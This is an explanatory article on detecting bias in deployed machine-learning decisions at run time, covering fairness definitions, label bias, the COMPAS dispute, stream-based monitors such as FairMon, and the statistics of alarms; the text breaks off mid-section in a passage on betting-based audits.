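# Detecting Bias in Machine-Learning Predictions at Run Time

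## What a runtime bias monitor can see

A runtime bias monitor is a program that runs alongside a deployed machine-learning model, reads its inputs and outputs, and raises an alarm when its decisions appear to treat people unfairly. Banks use such models to decide whom to lend to, courts to estimate who will reoffend, and employers to sort job applications. The unfairness usually concerns a protected attribute, such as sex, race or nationality, on the basis of which law or policy restricts unequal treatment.

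A runtime bias monitor observes a system's decisions without changing them. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) treats the deployed system as opaque and builds monitors that can only warn. The operator specifies a fairness requirement, typically that two rates may differ by no more than some tolerance, and the monitor checks after each new record whether the requirement still holds. The tool presented in *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) raises an alarm when the fairness formula is false. Other monitors return a range instead of a yes or no. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) defines a monitor as a function from the sequence of outcomes so far to an interval that contains the true value of the fairness measure with a stated probability.

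Before launch, an auditor has a fixed dataset, chooses what goes into it, and tests the model before it can harm anyone. A runtime monitor gets its records one at a time, in the order people apply, and nobody can rerun the year with other applicants. But its evidence comes from real use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, points out that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings that cannot account for real-world dynamics. Much of the available software still doesn't monitor models after launch. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), two free toolkits, AIF360 and Fairlearn, measure a model's fairness once, while Amazon's commercial SageMaker Clarify repeats its bias measurements on fresh live data at scheduled intervals.

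A single bias test can be out of date within five years. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, analysed about 497,000 records from Barcelona's public employment agency, where analysts use a vendor's search platform to draw up shortlists. Men's shortlisting rate exceeded women's by about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 and by less than 1.3 points in 2022, with no documented retraining in between. The overall shortlisting rate also roughly halved, from about 18% to 9%, which leaves less room for a gap, but the gap shrank by more, four-fifths. Galdón-Clavell leaves open whether the process became fairer or the pool of candidates changed.

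### Five definitions and one bank

Suppose a bank receives 200 loan applications, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. In each group 60 people would repay, so the base rate (the share of a group with the outcome the model predicts) is 60% in both. The bank's model approves all 60 people in group A who would repay. In group B it approves 40 of the 60 and rejects the other 20, together with everyone who would default. Below, $\hat{Y}=1$ means the bank approves, $Y=1$ means the person would repay, and $G$ is the person's group.

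**Demographic parity** means that each group receives the favourable decision at the same rate, within a tolerance $\epsilon$:

$$|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B)| \le \epsilon$$

The bank approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, so it fails for any tolerance below 20 points.

**Equalized odds** means that each group has the same true positive rate (here, the share of people who would repay that the bank approves) and the same false positive rate (the share of people who would default that it approves):

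$$|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=A) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=B)| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

The false positive rate is zero in both groups, but the true positive rate is 100% in group A and 67% in group B, so the bank fails again.

**Predictive parity** looks only at people with a positive prediction. The same share of them in each group should turn out to have the outcome:

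$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=A) = P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=B)$$

Everyone the bank approves repays, regardless of group, so the bank passes under this formula. The same 200 decisions are fair or unfair depending on the formula, a conflict that the COMPAS risk scores made famous.

The remaining two definitions concern single people. **Individual fairness** means that people who are similar in the respects that matter for the task receive similar decisions. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, gives the usual formula:

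$$D(M(x), M(x')) \le d(x, x')$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's output for an applicant with features $x$, $d$ measures how different two applicants are, and $D$ measures how different the decisions about them are. The difficulty is choosing $d$, because someone has to judge how many years in a steady job make up for a lower income, and that judgment can't be derived from a formula.

**Counterfactual fairness** means that a person's decision would have been the same had they belonged to the other group, with the causal effects of that change taken into account:

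$$\hat{Y}_{G \leftarrow A}(U) = \hat{Y}_{G \leftarrow B}(U)$$

$U$ stands for the person's unobserved background, which stays fixed. The arrow means that we set the group and let the consequences follow, so someone born into the other group might also have a different postcode and salary. The test therefore needs a causal diagram showing which features group membership affects. Changing only the group field on the form is a much weaker test.

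### What each check needs

The best-equipped monitor for this bank would have each applicant's features and group, the decision, and the later repayment record. It would also have access to the model's internals and training data, but few monitors have all of this.

Without access to the model's internals and training data, nobody can count how many group B applicants the bank trained on, look for suspect labels, or trace a rejection back to the examples behind it. All five definitions can still be checked in principle, but counterfactual checks need permission to run altered applications through the model, since a log of past decisions is not enough. In Barcelona, the vendor did not share its matching and ranking logic with the agency or the auditor. Galdón-Clavell could measure gaps but could not tell how much of each came from the pool of candidates, the platform's filters or the analysts'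 judgement.

A monitor that also lacks the later outcome cannot check equalized odds or predictive parity, since both formulas contain $Y$. Outcomes often take a long time to observe. For example, the COMPAS specification in FairMon has to establish whether a person reoffended within two years of screening. The problem is worse in lending, because the bank learns about repayment only from people to whom it lent. The 20 creditworthy people it turned away in group B have no repayment records. A monitor with perfect repayment records can therefore confirm that the bank satisfies predictive parity, but it cannot compute the true positive rates needed to detect that the bank violates equalized odds.

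A monitor cannot compare groups without data on which group each applicant belongs to. In Barcelona, 24% of the records lacked gender. A monitor can sometimes estimate the group, with some error, from a proxy, which is a feature such as postcode that carries information about a protected attribute. It can still check individual fairness when the group is missing, because that requires only features and decisions.

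If a monitor has a record of each person's group but not their features, it can do little more than compare rates between groups. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard warning about Simpson's paradox. A university's admissions can look unfair overall even when every department admits men and women at the same rate, because men and women may apply to the departments in different proportions. Comparing men with women within each department solves this, but requires a record of the department. Galdón-Clavell had no data on qualifications, skills or experience, and so could not compare equally qualified candidates.

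Even the decision can be missing from the data a monitor receives. In Barcelona, the analyst sees only the profiles that match a search, and the agency has no record of those the platform filters out.

### How skewed training data shows up in decisions

Training data is skewed when it under-represents some people, records past unfair decisions as correct, or links a group to an outcome in a way that does not hold once the model is deployed. Each of these should have a detectable effect on the model's predictions.

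A model trained on too few examples of a group can make surprisingly few additional mistakes about its members. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training portion of seven datasets and tested the models on untouched data. Even when they removed the group completely, the gap in true positive rates grew significantly in only two of eight comparisons: from 0.08 to 0.21 between men and women in an income dataset, and from 0.01 to 0.06 between men and women in a set of chest images. The absence of an alert from a monitor is therefore weak evidence that the training data covered everyone.

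Labels that record past discrimination do far more damage. Ceccon and colleagues took people in the disadvantaged group who had a good outcome and relabelled some of them as bad. Relabelling a fifth of them widened the gap in the income data from 0.08 to 0.21, and relabelling all of them widened it to 0.55. In the chest images the gap went from 0.01 to 0.48. The affected group's true positive rate fell, while in several datasets the other group's rate hardly moved. Two datasets showed no significant change even when all of these people were relabelled, and in both the remaining features predicted the protected attribute poorly. That makes sense, because without a proxy for the attribute a model has no good way to reproduce past discrimination in predictions about new people. Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that when a fifth of the labels are wrong, it may be better to leave the group out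 of the training data. Most of the differences supporting this are smaller than their own standard deviations, so I would treat it only as a possibility.

The last kind of skew may be invisible at launch. Suppose that short spells with one employer used to predict default and were more common in group B. Then steady contract work spreads in group B, and its members repay as well as anyone, but the model still scores them lower. This skew appears as a gap that opens over time. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) calls it "fairness drift" when a once-fair model becomes biased as conditions change. The model's own decisions can also contribute to the change. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023) describes feedback between a system and the people it judges that reinforces old biases and creates new ones.

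Each of these traces can have more than one cause. A low approval rate in group B, for example, could result from any of the three kinds of skew or from a real difference in ability to repay.

### How a biased model can score 100%

Suppose the bank's model was trained on the decisions of its former loan officers, who approved all 60 applicants in group A who would repay but only 40 of the 60 in group B. The model reproduces those decisions exactly, so when scored against them it is 100% accurate and satisfies equalized odds. A rival model that approved exactly the 120 applicants who would repay would disagree with the officers 20 times and score 90%. Scored against actual repayment, the rival would be 100% accurate and the bank's model 90%. A developer who had only the officers' decisions and picked the model that scored higher would therefore pick the discriminatory one.

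*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) formalizes this process as one in which some true positives in one group are labeled negative in the training data, but no true negatives are labeled positive. Fairness measures don't protect against this bias if they rely on the same labels. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) notes that many of them, including equality of false positive rates, rest on the implicit assumption that the "true" labels in the test set are accurate. In a simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), the predictor stayed calibrated for the affected group, meaning its probabilities matched the observed frequencies, because both were measured against the biased label.

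Better labels can reverse the conclusion. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) describes work by Wick and colleagues, who simulated fair labels for the test set and found that fairness and accuracy rose together. Real datasets that allow this comparison are rare. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) use one with 856 records, which contains both people's guesses about how pupils would do at school and the pupils' actual results. They train on the guesses and test on the results, which they consider less biased but not free of bias. A bank's repayment records could serve the same purpose, but they don't cover the applicants it rejected.

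When no better labels exist, access to the training data still allows a rough check. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) take images in which annotators have outlined an object and flag the pixels where a model confidently contradicts the annotator. They then compare how often this happens in each group. They caution that the flags may also reflect the model's own systematic errors.

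### Uncertainty about one applicant

One of the rejected applicants in group B is a 26-year-old woman who has been self-employed for a year and has a middling credit score. The model estimates her chance of repaying at 55%, below the bank's cut-off of 60%.

The 55% could rest on 10,000 past borrowers just like her, of whom 5,500 repaid. The bank then knows the odds well but still cannot tell whether she will repay. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much data of the same kind the bank collects, because the features do not determine the outcome. Or the 55% could rest on nine such borrowers, of whom five repaid. The true share might then be 35% or 75%, and a few hundred more records would narrow it down. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge or data, so more of either could reduce it.

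Neither kind of uncertainty rules out bias. A group with few examples in the training data tends to have more epistemic uncertainty. Biased labels are more misleading. If the loan officers wrongly gave bad labels to a third of the creditworthy people like her, for reasons that appear nowhere on the form, the training data contains good and bad labels for identical features. More decisions from the same officers would not remove the resulting uncertainty, so it counts as aleatoric even though discrimination caused it. Separating bias from uncertainty takes further methods, such as retraining the model. The bank can respond to either kind of uncertainty with abstention, which means passing the case to a person or a fallback rule instead of letting the model decide. Passing it to a person helps only if that person does not share the old officers' biases.

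### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Decisions and group labels are enough to support the claim that a bank approves group A more often than group B, which describes group outcomes without specifying their cause. Ferrara lists chance in the sample, historical prejudice in the training data and the model's workings as possible causes of such a gap. In Barcelona, analysts shortlisted 9.00% of women and 11.87% of men for full-time jobs. Galdón-Clavell presents this as a difference in outcomes, without attributing it to any one part of the process.

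"She would have got the loan had she been in group A" is a claim about what one decision depended on, and it can be true even when the group rates are equal. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another. The two effects cancel in the totals, but the model still judges individual members by different rules. Unequal rates don't prove the claim either, as in the example of the university whose departments are all fair.

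"The bank rejected her because of skewed training data" is a different claim. It means that a model trained on fuller or more accurate records would have approved her. This could be true even if the bank would have rejected her in either group, perhaps because it had hardly any self-employed borrowers to learn from. A bank that wrote a rule against group B by hand would discriminate without any training data. Even the complete dataset may not show whether the data is skewed. *How to be fair?* (2024) assumes a fair world with equal rates and calculates whether biased labelling could have turned it into the data at hand. This is improbable for one example dataset and possible for another, but the calculation doesn't show whether it happened.

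Her rejection alone cannot establish the claim about group outcomes, because a rate describes a collection of decisions. The bank rejects a given member of group B with probability 0.6 if it approves 40% of the group, and 0.4 if it approves 60%. One rejection therefore favours the lower approval rate by odds of only 3 to 2, and it gives no information about group A. Adding one approval from group A barely helps, because that pair of results would occur one time in four even if the bank approved 50% of both groups. For this reason, Baumeister and colleagues split a system's single long log into many independent trials before estimating rates. A check on one decision has to compare it with something other than a rate, such as the decision on a similar applicant or the model's answer to the same application with the group changed.

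## COMPAS risk scores: choosing which kind of unfairness to monitor

COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to commit another crime. In Broward County, Florida, defendants answer a questionnaire after their arrest. The county uses the resulting score, from 1 (lowest risk) to 10, mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The dispute over the tool's fairness began in 2016, when *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by reporters at the news organisation ProPublica, compared two years of scores with the defendants' later arrests and concluded that the tool was biased against Black people. Northpointe, the tool's developer, used the same data to argue that it was not.

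The reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people through a public records request and kept the 11,757 whom the county had assessed before trial. They then searched court and jail records for the same names and dates of birth, and in a sample of 400 cases about 4% of the matches were wrong. A defendant counted as a reoffender if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. Any score above 4, which COMPAS labels medium or high, counted as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The results for the 6,150 Black and white defendants in the two-year data were:

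| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share re-arrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: share flagged among those not re-arrested | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: share not flagged among those re-arrested | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value: share re-arrested among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the two middle rows. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants nearly twice as often as white ones, and among those who did, it had missed white defendants far more often. Northpointe pointed to the bottom row, which shows that flagged defendants reoffended at roughly the same rate in both groups. COMPAS therefore violated equalized odds but came close to predictive parity. On the same records, a monitor with a tolerance of 10 percentage points would have raised an alarm if its operator had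 chosen equalized odds, but not if the operator had chosen predictive parity.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are connected by simple counting. Take a group of $N$ people with base rate $p$, and write PPV for the positive predictive value, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate. The tool correctly flags $pN(1-\mathrm{FNR})$ people and wrongly flags $(1-p)N \cdot \mathrm{FPR}$. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is $(1-\mathrm{PPV})/\mathrm{PPV}$, so

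$$\frac{(1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR}}{p\,(1-\mathrm{FNR})} = \frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}$$

and therefore

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR}).$$

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. Suppose that 60% of flags prove right (the PPV) and the tool misses 35% of reoffenders (the FNR). In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 0.5, it correctly flags 325 of the 500 reoffenders. For 60% of flags to be right, it must also flag about 217 of the 500 others, a false positive rate of 43%. In a group of the same size with a base rate of 0.4, it correctly flags 260 of the 400 reoffenders and wrongly flags about 173 of the 600 others, a false positive rate of 29%. The difference in base rates would produce this 14-point gap for any tool with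 the same PPV and FNR.

The actual gap in Broward County was larger, at 21 points, because COMPAS also missed fewer Black reoffenders than white ones. An operator could shift the imbalance from one kind of error to the other, but Chouldechova calculated that if PPV stayed at the white defendants' 59%, bringing the Black false positive rate down to the white level would raise the Black false negative rate to around 70%. She prefers, at least in some cases, to let PPV differ between the groups, for example by using different cut-offs.

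The formula applies to a yes-or-no flag, so one might hope to avoid the conflict by giving judges the score itself. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, ruled this out. They require the score to be calibrated, so that it matches the observed frequency of reoffending in each group. They also require that reoffenders have the same average score $y$ in both groups, and that everyone else has the same average score $x$. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to its number of reoffenders. Per person, that gives

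$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p.$$

Each base rate gives a different line in $x$ and $y$, and two such lines cross only at $x=0$, $y=1$, where the score predicts everyone's outcome perfectly. The three requirements can therefore hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool never makes a mistake. A monitor that checks all three with no tolerance will raise an alarm in almost any real use.

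### How close a tool can come to meeting them all

*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, 2023) shows that with a small margin of error, many models have nearly equal false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values across groups, even when base rates differ moderately. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes tests on 18 real datasets in which the practical trade-offs were often smaller than the impossibility results imply.

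At Broward's base rates, it seems possible to keep all three gaps between Black and white defendants under 10 points. Suppose a tool wrongly flagged 37% of the Black defendants and 29% of the white defendants who did not reoffend, and missed 34% and 42% of those who did. By Chouldechova's formula, its flags would be right 65% of the time for Black defendants and 56% for white ones. The tool would be about as accurate as COMPAS. But achieving these rates with the existing scores would probably require a higher cut-off for Black defendants than for white ones, so two people with the same score could be treated differently because of their race.

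*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) studies features from which a developer has partly removed information about group membership. It finds that the more the groups' base rates differ, the less fair a model must be to keep the same predictive power. The paper also proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify a model as fair. A monitor can therefore establish that a model broke a particular rule, but not that the model is fair, even if it finds no violation of any rule on its list.

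Some results avoid the conflict by changing the problem. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes a result by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, who keep the scores calibrated and equalise the error rates only in the decisions made from them, though those decisions would still violate predictive parity. The paper's own result allows people to change their behaviour in response to the rule, and a designer can then achieve both equal error rates and predictive parity. Since the counting formula still holds, this can work for an imperfect tool only if people's responses make the base rates equal. Nothing in the Broward data suggests that COMPAS had this effect.

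### Different risks or different policing

Some researchers doubt that a gap in error rates is evidence of unfairness. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, names Corbett-Davies and Goel among those who question whether it is useful to compare these rates across races. They argue that error rates depend on how risk is distributed within each group as well as on how the tool treats people.

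Even a score that is exactly right about everyone's risk can produce different error rates for different groups. Suppose the score has only two values, 20% and 60%, and the court flags everyone at 60%. Group A has 500 people at each level, while group B has 750 at 20% and 250 at 60%. The court flags 200 of the 600 people in group A who will not reoffend, or 33%, and 100 of the 700 in group B, or 14%. The false negative rates are 25% in group A and 50% in group B. But people with the same risk always receive the same treatment, and 60% of the people flagged in each group will reoffend. The COMPAS scores in Broward were distributed similarly, with white defendants concentrated at the low end and Black defendants spread evenly from 1 to 10.

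There are two reasons not to dismiss the gap on these grounds. The first is that it has consequences even if nobody intended it. Chouldechova shows that if every flag adds a fixed penalty, the difference in average penalty between Black and white defendants who don't reoffend equals that penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a flag meant 12 months in jail instead of release, then with a gap of 21 percentage points, Black defendants who don't reoffend would spend an average of two and a half months longer in jail than white defendants who don't reoffend.

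Recorded differences between defendants also explain only part of the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge reduced the ratio to 1.7. This weakens the argument from risk distributions but does not refute it, because the COMPAS survey has more than 130 questions, and defendants of the same age with the same record may still answer differently.

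A more basic objection is that everyone in this dispute measures reoffending by re-arrest, and police fail to identify many offenders. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. If 60% of both groups reoffended, and police caught 85% of the Black reoffenders and 65% of the white ones, the recorded base rates would be 51% and 39%, as in Broward County, even though the groups reoffended at the same rate. These catch rates are invented, and nobody in the dispute has measured the real ones. But if anything like this happened, the "different risks" in the data would partly be differences in policing, and a score could look calibrated because it predicted arrests well.

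The objection also weakens ProPublica's figures. Some of the 805 Black and 349 white defendants it counted as false positives may have committed crimes without being caught. A runtime monitor cannot identify these cases because the only outcomes it receives are arrests, but its operator can choose the measure according to the harm at stake. If a flag leads to detention, the false positive rate comes closest to measuring how often the tool causes someone to be detained needlessly. A monitor should then track that rate, even though a gap between groups would not prove discrimination.

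### Replaying COMPAS as a stream

A re-arrest can come the day after screening, but it takes two years to confirm that someone was not re-arrested in that time. Barenstein found that ProPublica's data processing mishandled this difference. It kept everyone with at least two years of follow-up, but also anyone re-arrested within two years, however recently they had been screened. As a result, the data included 998 people screened after April 1, 2014, all of them reoffenders.

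Removing them lowers the base rate from 51% to 43% for Black defendants and from 39% to 30% for white defendants. The predictive values fall from 63% to 55% and from 59% to 49%, respectively. The false positive rates do not change, because they cover only people who were not re-arrested. The false negative rates barely change, because COMPAS had flagged 62% of the extra reoffenders and 63% of the others. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds after the correction. Northpointe's measure is more sensitive to this error, and a monitor that tracked predictive parity and counted each arrest as it came in would repeat the error every day with its most recent cases.

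Baumeister and colleagues avoided this when they replayed the Broward records in date order, as if COMPAS were still running. They wrote their monitor in RTLola, a language that describes a monitor as a set of equations over streams of data. Each screening record contains a date and the defendant's identifier, group and score, and each re-arrest record contains a date and an identifier. The monitor waits 730 days after a defendant's first screening, then checks whether a re-arrest came in during that time. It then adds the person to the totals for their group and deletes the individual record to free memory. Once a day it compares the groups' true positive rates and their false positive rates, and raises an alarm if the highest and lowest values of either rate differ by more than 0.1.

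The first few cases could easily produce an extreme rate by luck. To prevent this, the monitor starts with a prior, a guess about each rate, and a weight for that guess. If $n$ people in a group meet the condition, for example by having no re-arrest, and COMPAS flagged $k$ of them, the estimate is

$$\frac{k + \gamma\kappa}{n + \kappa}$$

where $\gamma$ is the guess and $\kappa$ its weight. For COMPAS, Baumeister and colleagues set $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 100$, which is like starting each group with 100 imaginary people, half of them flagged. If COMPAS had flagged 8 of the first 10 people, the raw rate would be 80% but the estimate only 53%. With more data the imaginary people matter less. At ProPublica's false positive rates, the estimates would differ by more than 0.1 once each group had about 90 people without a re-arrest.

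The monitor raised its alarm less than a month after the first two-year outcomes became available, and the gap stayed well above the threshold from then on. Its rates differ from ProPublica's because Baumeister and colleagues count scores above 6 as high risk, a cut-off they attribute to ProPublica, which actually used scores above 4. This probably makes little difference to the result, because Chouldechova found a large imbalance at the higher cut-off too.

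The two-year wait is a more serious limitation. The data begins in January 2013 and ends in December 2014, so the county had already scored every defendant in it before the monitor could issue its first warning. Baumeister and colleagues reply that courts use such tools for a long time, so a two-year delay matters comparatively little. That is reasonable for a tool that stays the same for a decade, but less so for one its developer updates every year or two, because the warning would then be about a version no longer in use.

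The settings must also be chosen carefully. Baumeister and colleagues chose them partly by simulating a university that assigns students to seminars with limited places. With a weight of 80 and a threshold of 0.1, a lottery set off 187 times as many alarms as an algorithm designed to accept men and women at equal rates. With a weight of 30, the ratio was only about 6. A lottery favours nobody, so its alarms come from chance. A prior makes such alarms rarer but doesn't limit their probability, unlike the methods with statistical guarantees in the next section.

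### FairMon and Google Play

The RTLola specification for COMPAS took 30 lines to cover just the true positive rates, and Baumeister and colleagues concede that writing one is error-prone even for experts. Their later tool, FairMon, adds an operator for conditional probabilities and plots the rates as they change. If the prediction, the outcome and the group are already available as true-or-false inputs, a fairness rule fits on one line:

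`trigger abs(y_hat.prob(given: g ∧ ¬y) - y_hat.prob(given: ¬g ∧ ¬y)) > ε`

Here `y_hat` means that the tool flagged the person, `y` that the person reoffended, and `g` that they belong to the group in question; `¬` means "not" and `∧` means "and". The line raises an alarm when the false positive rates of the two groups differ by more than `ε`. Baumeister and colleagues present it as equalized odds, but it covers only half of that definition. Checking the true positive rates would need a second line with `y` in place of `¬y`. The full COMPAS specification for true positive rates shrinks only to 13 lines, because it still has to match re-arrests to screenings. It updates at each re-arrest instead of waiting for the two years to end. This could give an earlier warning, though at first it would be based only on people who reoffended quickly.

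Baumeister and colleagues also connected FairMon to a system now in use. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to give reasons for every moderation decision and to state whether they used automation, and the European Commission collects these statements in a database. Instagram alone files about 5.5 million records a day. Loading one day of them took nearly two hours, but only eight minutes once the team filtered for the 380,000 it needed.

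The team compared how often Google moderated Play Store content automatically in different languages in December 2025. The automated share stayed above 90% all month for Italian and English. For German, it swung widely and often fell below 80%, but came close to 100% at weekends.

This difference in how Google handles content does not yet show that anyone got a worse decision. The team had no record of which decisions were correct, so the comparison resembles demographic parity. It is also unclear which speakers, if any, are worse off. Italian and English speakers would be if automated decisions are less accurate, but German speakers would be if human review is slower or stricter. Language is also only a proxy for nationality, since many people who publish in English live outside English-speaking countries.

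Baumeister and colleagues suggest that the gap may reflect too few fluent human moderators and too much reliance on automation. The weekend pattern fits a German-speaking team that works Monday to Friday. A shortage of fluent moderators is a less convincing explanation for English, which was among the most automated languages. Google may instead receive a different mix of content in each language, with English and Italian having more of the spam that software catches easily. Comparing the languages within a single type of content would test this.

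## Loan decisions: how much data an alarm needs

Suppose a bank has approved 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 50 of 100 from group B. Cano and colleagues note that a monitor can report such a gap in past decisions with a running average and no assumptions. It is harder to tell whether the model is more likely to approve people from group A, because even if it approved both groups with probability 55%, a gap of at least 10 points would arise by chance about one time in six. Some monitors limit the probability of an alarm caused by chance alone, which the prior in the COMPAS monitor did not do, but they have to wait for more decisions.

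### An interval that updates after every decision

Henzinger and colleagues simulate a bank as a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of the next event depends only on the current state. An applicant arrives from one of two groups, the bank approves or rejects the loan, and anyone who gets a loan repays it or defaults. The monitor receives these events but not their probabilities.

To estimate the approval gap, the monitor matches the first decision about group A with the first about group B, the second with the second, and so on. A pair scores +1 if the bank approved only the applicant from group A, −1 if it approved only the one from group B, and 0 if it treated both alike. The average score estimates the gap. After $n$ pairs, the monitor returns the interval

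$$\text{average score} \pm \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

where $\delta$ is the probability of error that the operator accepts. For the bank above, with $\delta = 0.05$, the gap is 10 points plus or minus 27, so the monitor cannot yet rule out that the model favours group B.

Updating the interval took 13 microseconds per event on a 2017 laptop, and a monitor for the gap in true positive rates took 22. Memory use is also low. If applicants from group B are rare, unmatched decisions about group A would accumulate in memory, so Henzinger and colleagues store only the counts and draw the order at random. This does no harm as long as the decisions are independent of each other.

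The main weakness is that the interval is valid only if every applicant from a group has the same chance of approval, regardless of the bank's earlier decisions. A bank violates this condition if it retrains its model every month or becomes stricter when its lending budget runs low. The simulations were built to meet the condition, and their intervals centred on the true gap as expected, but they don't test the method on a real bank.

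The method needs far more data when the monitor cannot observe everything that affects the next event. In a second simulation, the bank had 171 internal states, including credit scores, and the monitor observed only groups and decisions. It then needed an upper bound on the chain's mixing time, which is roughly how long it takes for the starting state to stop mattering. The only bound available was about 170,000 steps. After 700 million steps, the estimate had nearly settled, but the interval still covered every possible gap from −100 to 100 points. Narrowing it to plus or minus 10 points would take about a trillion observations, or hundreds of thousands of years for a bank with a million applicants a year. Henzinger and colleagues attribute the wide interval mostly to the pessimistic bound, and in a smaller example a realistic bound gave much tighter intervals.

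### How many decisions a measurement takes

The width of the interval comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the share $\hat{p}$ observed in $n$ independent decisions is likely to be from the true probability $p$:

$$P(|\hat{p} - p| \ge \epsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to $\delta$ gives the number of decisions needed for a margin of $\epsilon$:

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

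Suppose the bank wants to know the gap to within 5 points with 95% confidence. The simplest way is to estimate each group's approval rate to within 2.5 points, with a 2.5% chance of error for each. That takes $\ln(80)/(2 \times 0.025^2)$, or about 3,506 decisions per group. Halving the 5-point margin would quadruple the number of decisions needed.

If group B makes up 5% of applicants, the bank has to process about 70,000 applications to see 3,506 from group B. At 5,000 applications a year, this would take 14 years. By then the bank would know group A's approval rate far more precisely than it needs to, so it can instead accept a margin of about 4 points for group B and 1 point for group A. This requires about 1,325 decisions about group B and 26,500 in total, which would still take more than five years.

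Pairing the decisions, as Henzinger and colleagues do, takes 2,952 pairs for the same margin, which is better than 3,506 decisions per group when the groups are of similar size. When group B makes up 5% of applicants, pairing takes about 59,000 applications because it leaves most decisions about group A unused.

### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

These numbers apply to a bank that decides in advance when to check for a gap. For that bank, a 95% guarantee means that the interval computed at the chosen moment has at most a 5% chance of missing the true gap. Henzinger and colleagues call this pointwise soundness. A monitor that can raise an alarm after every decision needs what they call uniform soundness, which at 95% means there is at most a 5% chance that any interval, from the first decision onwards, misses the true gap.

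Suppose a bank is fair and runs a test with a 5% false alarm rate ten times. If each test uses a fresh batch of decisions, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. If each test reuses all the decisions so far, the chance is about 19%, because the tests share data and their results are correlated. Running more tests raises the chance of a false alarm further.

Henzinger and colleagues prove that a monitor with the pointwise guarantee can be certain to fail eventually. Their example is a fair coin that scores +1 or −1. The Hoeffding interval around the average shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{1/n}$, but the largest swings of the average shrink slightly more slowly, in proportion to $\sqrt{(\ln \ln n)/n}$, so the interval eventually misses the true mean of zero. This matters little in practice for a 95% interval, because $\ln \ln n$ becomes large enough only at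 around $10^{17}$ tosses, but less conservative tests fail much sooner.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, measured the effect of repeated testing on credit default records and US census data. They ran an ordinary significance test after each batch of records, without correcting for the repetition. It sometimes detected an unfair model sooner than their own method, but only in settings where it also flagged a fair model as unfair about half the time or more. They then corrected for the repetition by halving the permitted error rate with each batch, so at an overall rate of 5%, the tenth test may raise a false alarm only 0.005% of the time. This controlled false alarms while the model stayed the same, but it usually took longer to detect the unfair model.

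An interval can also be widened to hold at all moments simultaneously. A 5-point margin then takes about 15,300 pairs instead of 2,952, according to Henzinger and colleagues' formula. Their experiments used only the pointwise interval, which needs fewer pairs but is valid for one moment at a time.

### Betting that the bank is unfair

Chugg and colleagues avoid measuring the gap. They imagine a sceptic who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each pair of decisions before seeing it. If the bank approves the applicant from group A, let $\hat{Y}^A = 1$, and otherwise 0, and likewise for group B. After each pair, the sceptic's wealth is multiplied by

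$$1 + \lambda(\hat{Y}^A - \hat{Y}^B)$$

where $\lambda$ is the stake. With a stake of 0.2, wealth grows by 20% when the bank approves only the applicant from group A, falls by 20% when it approves only the one from group B, and otherwise stays the same.

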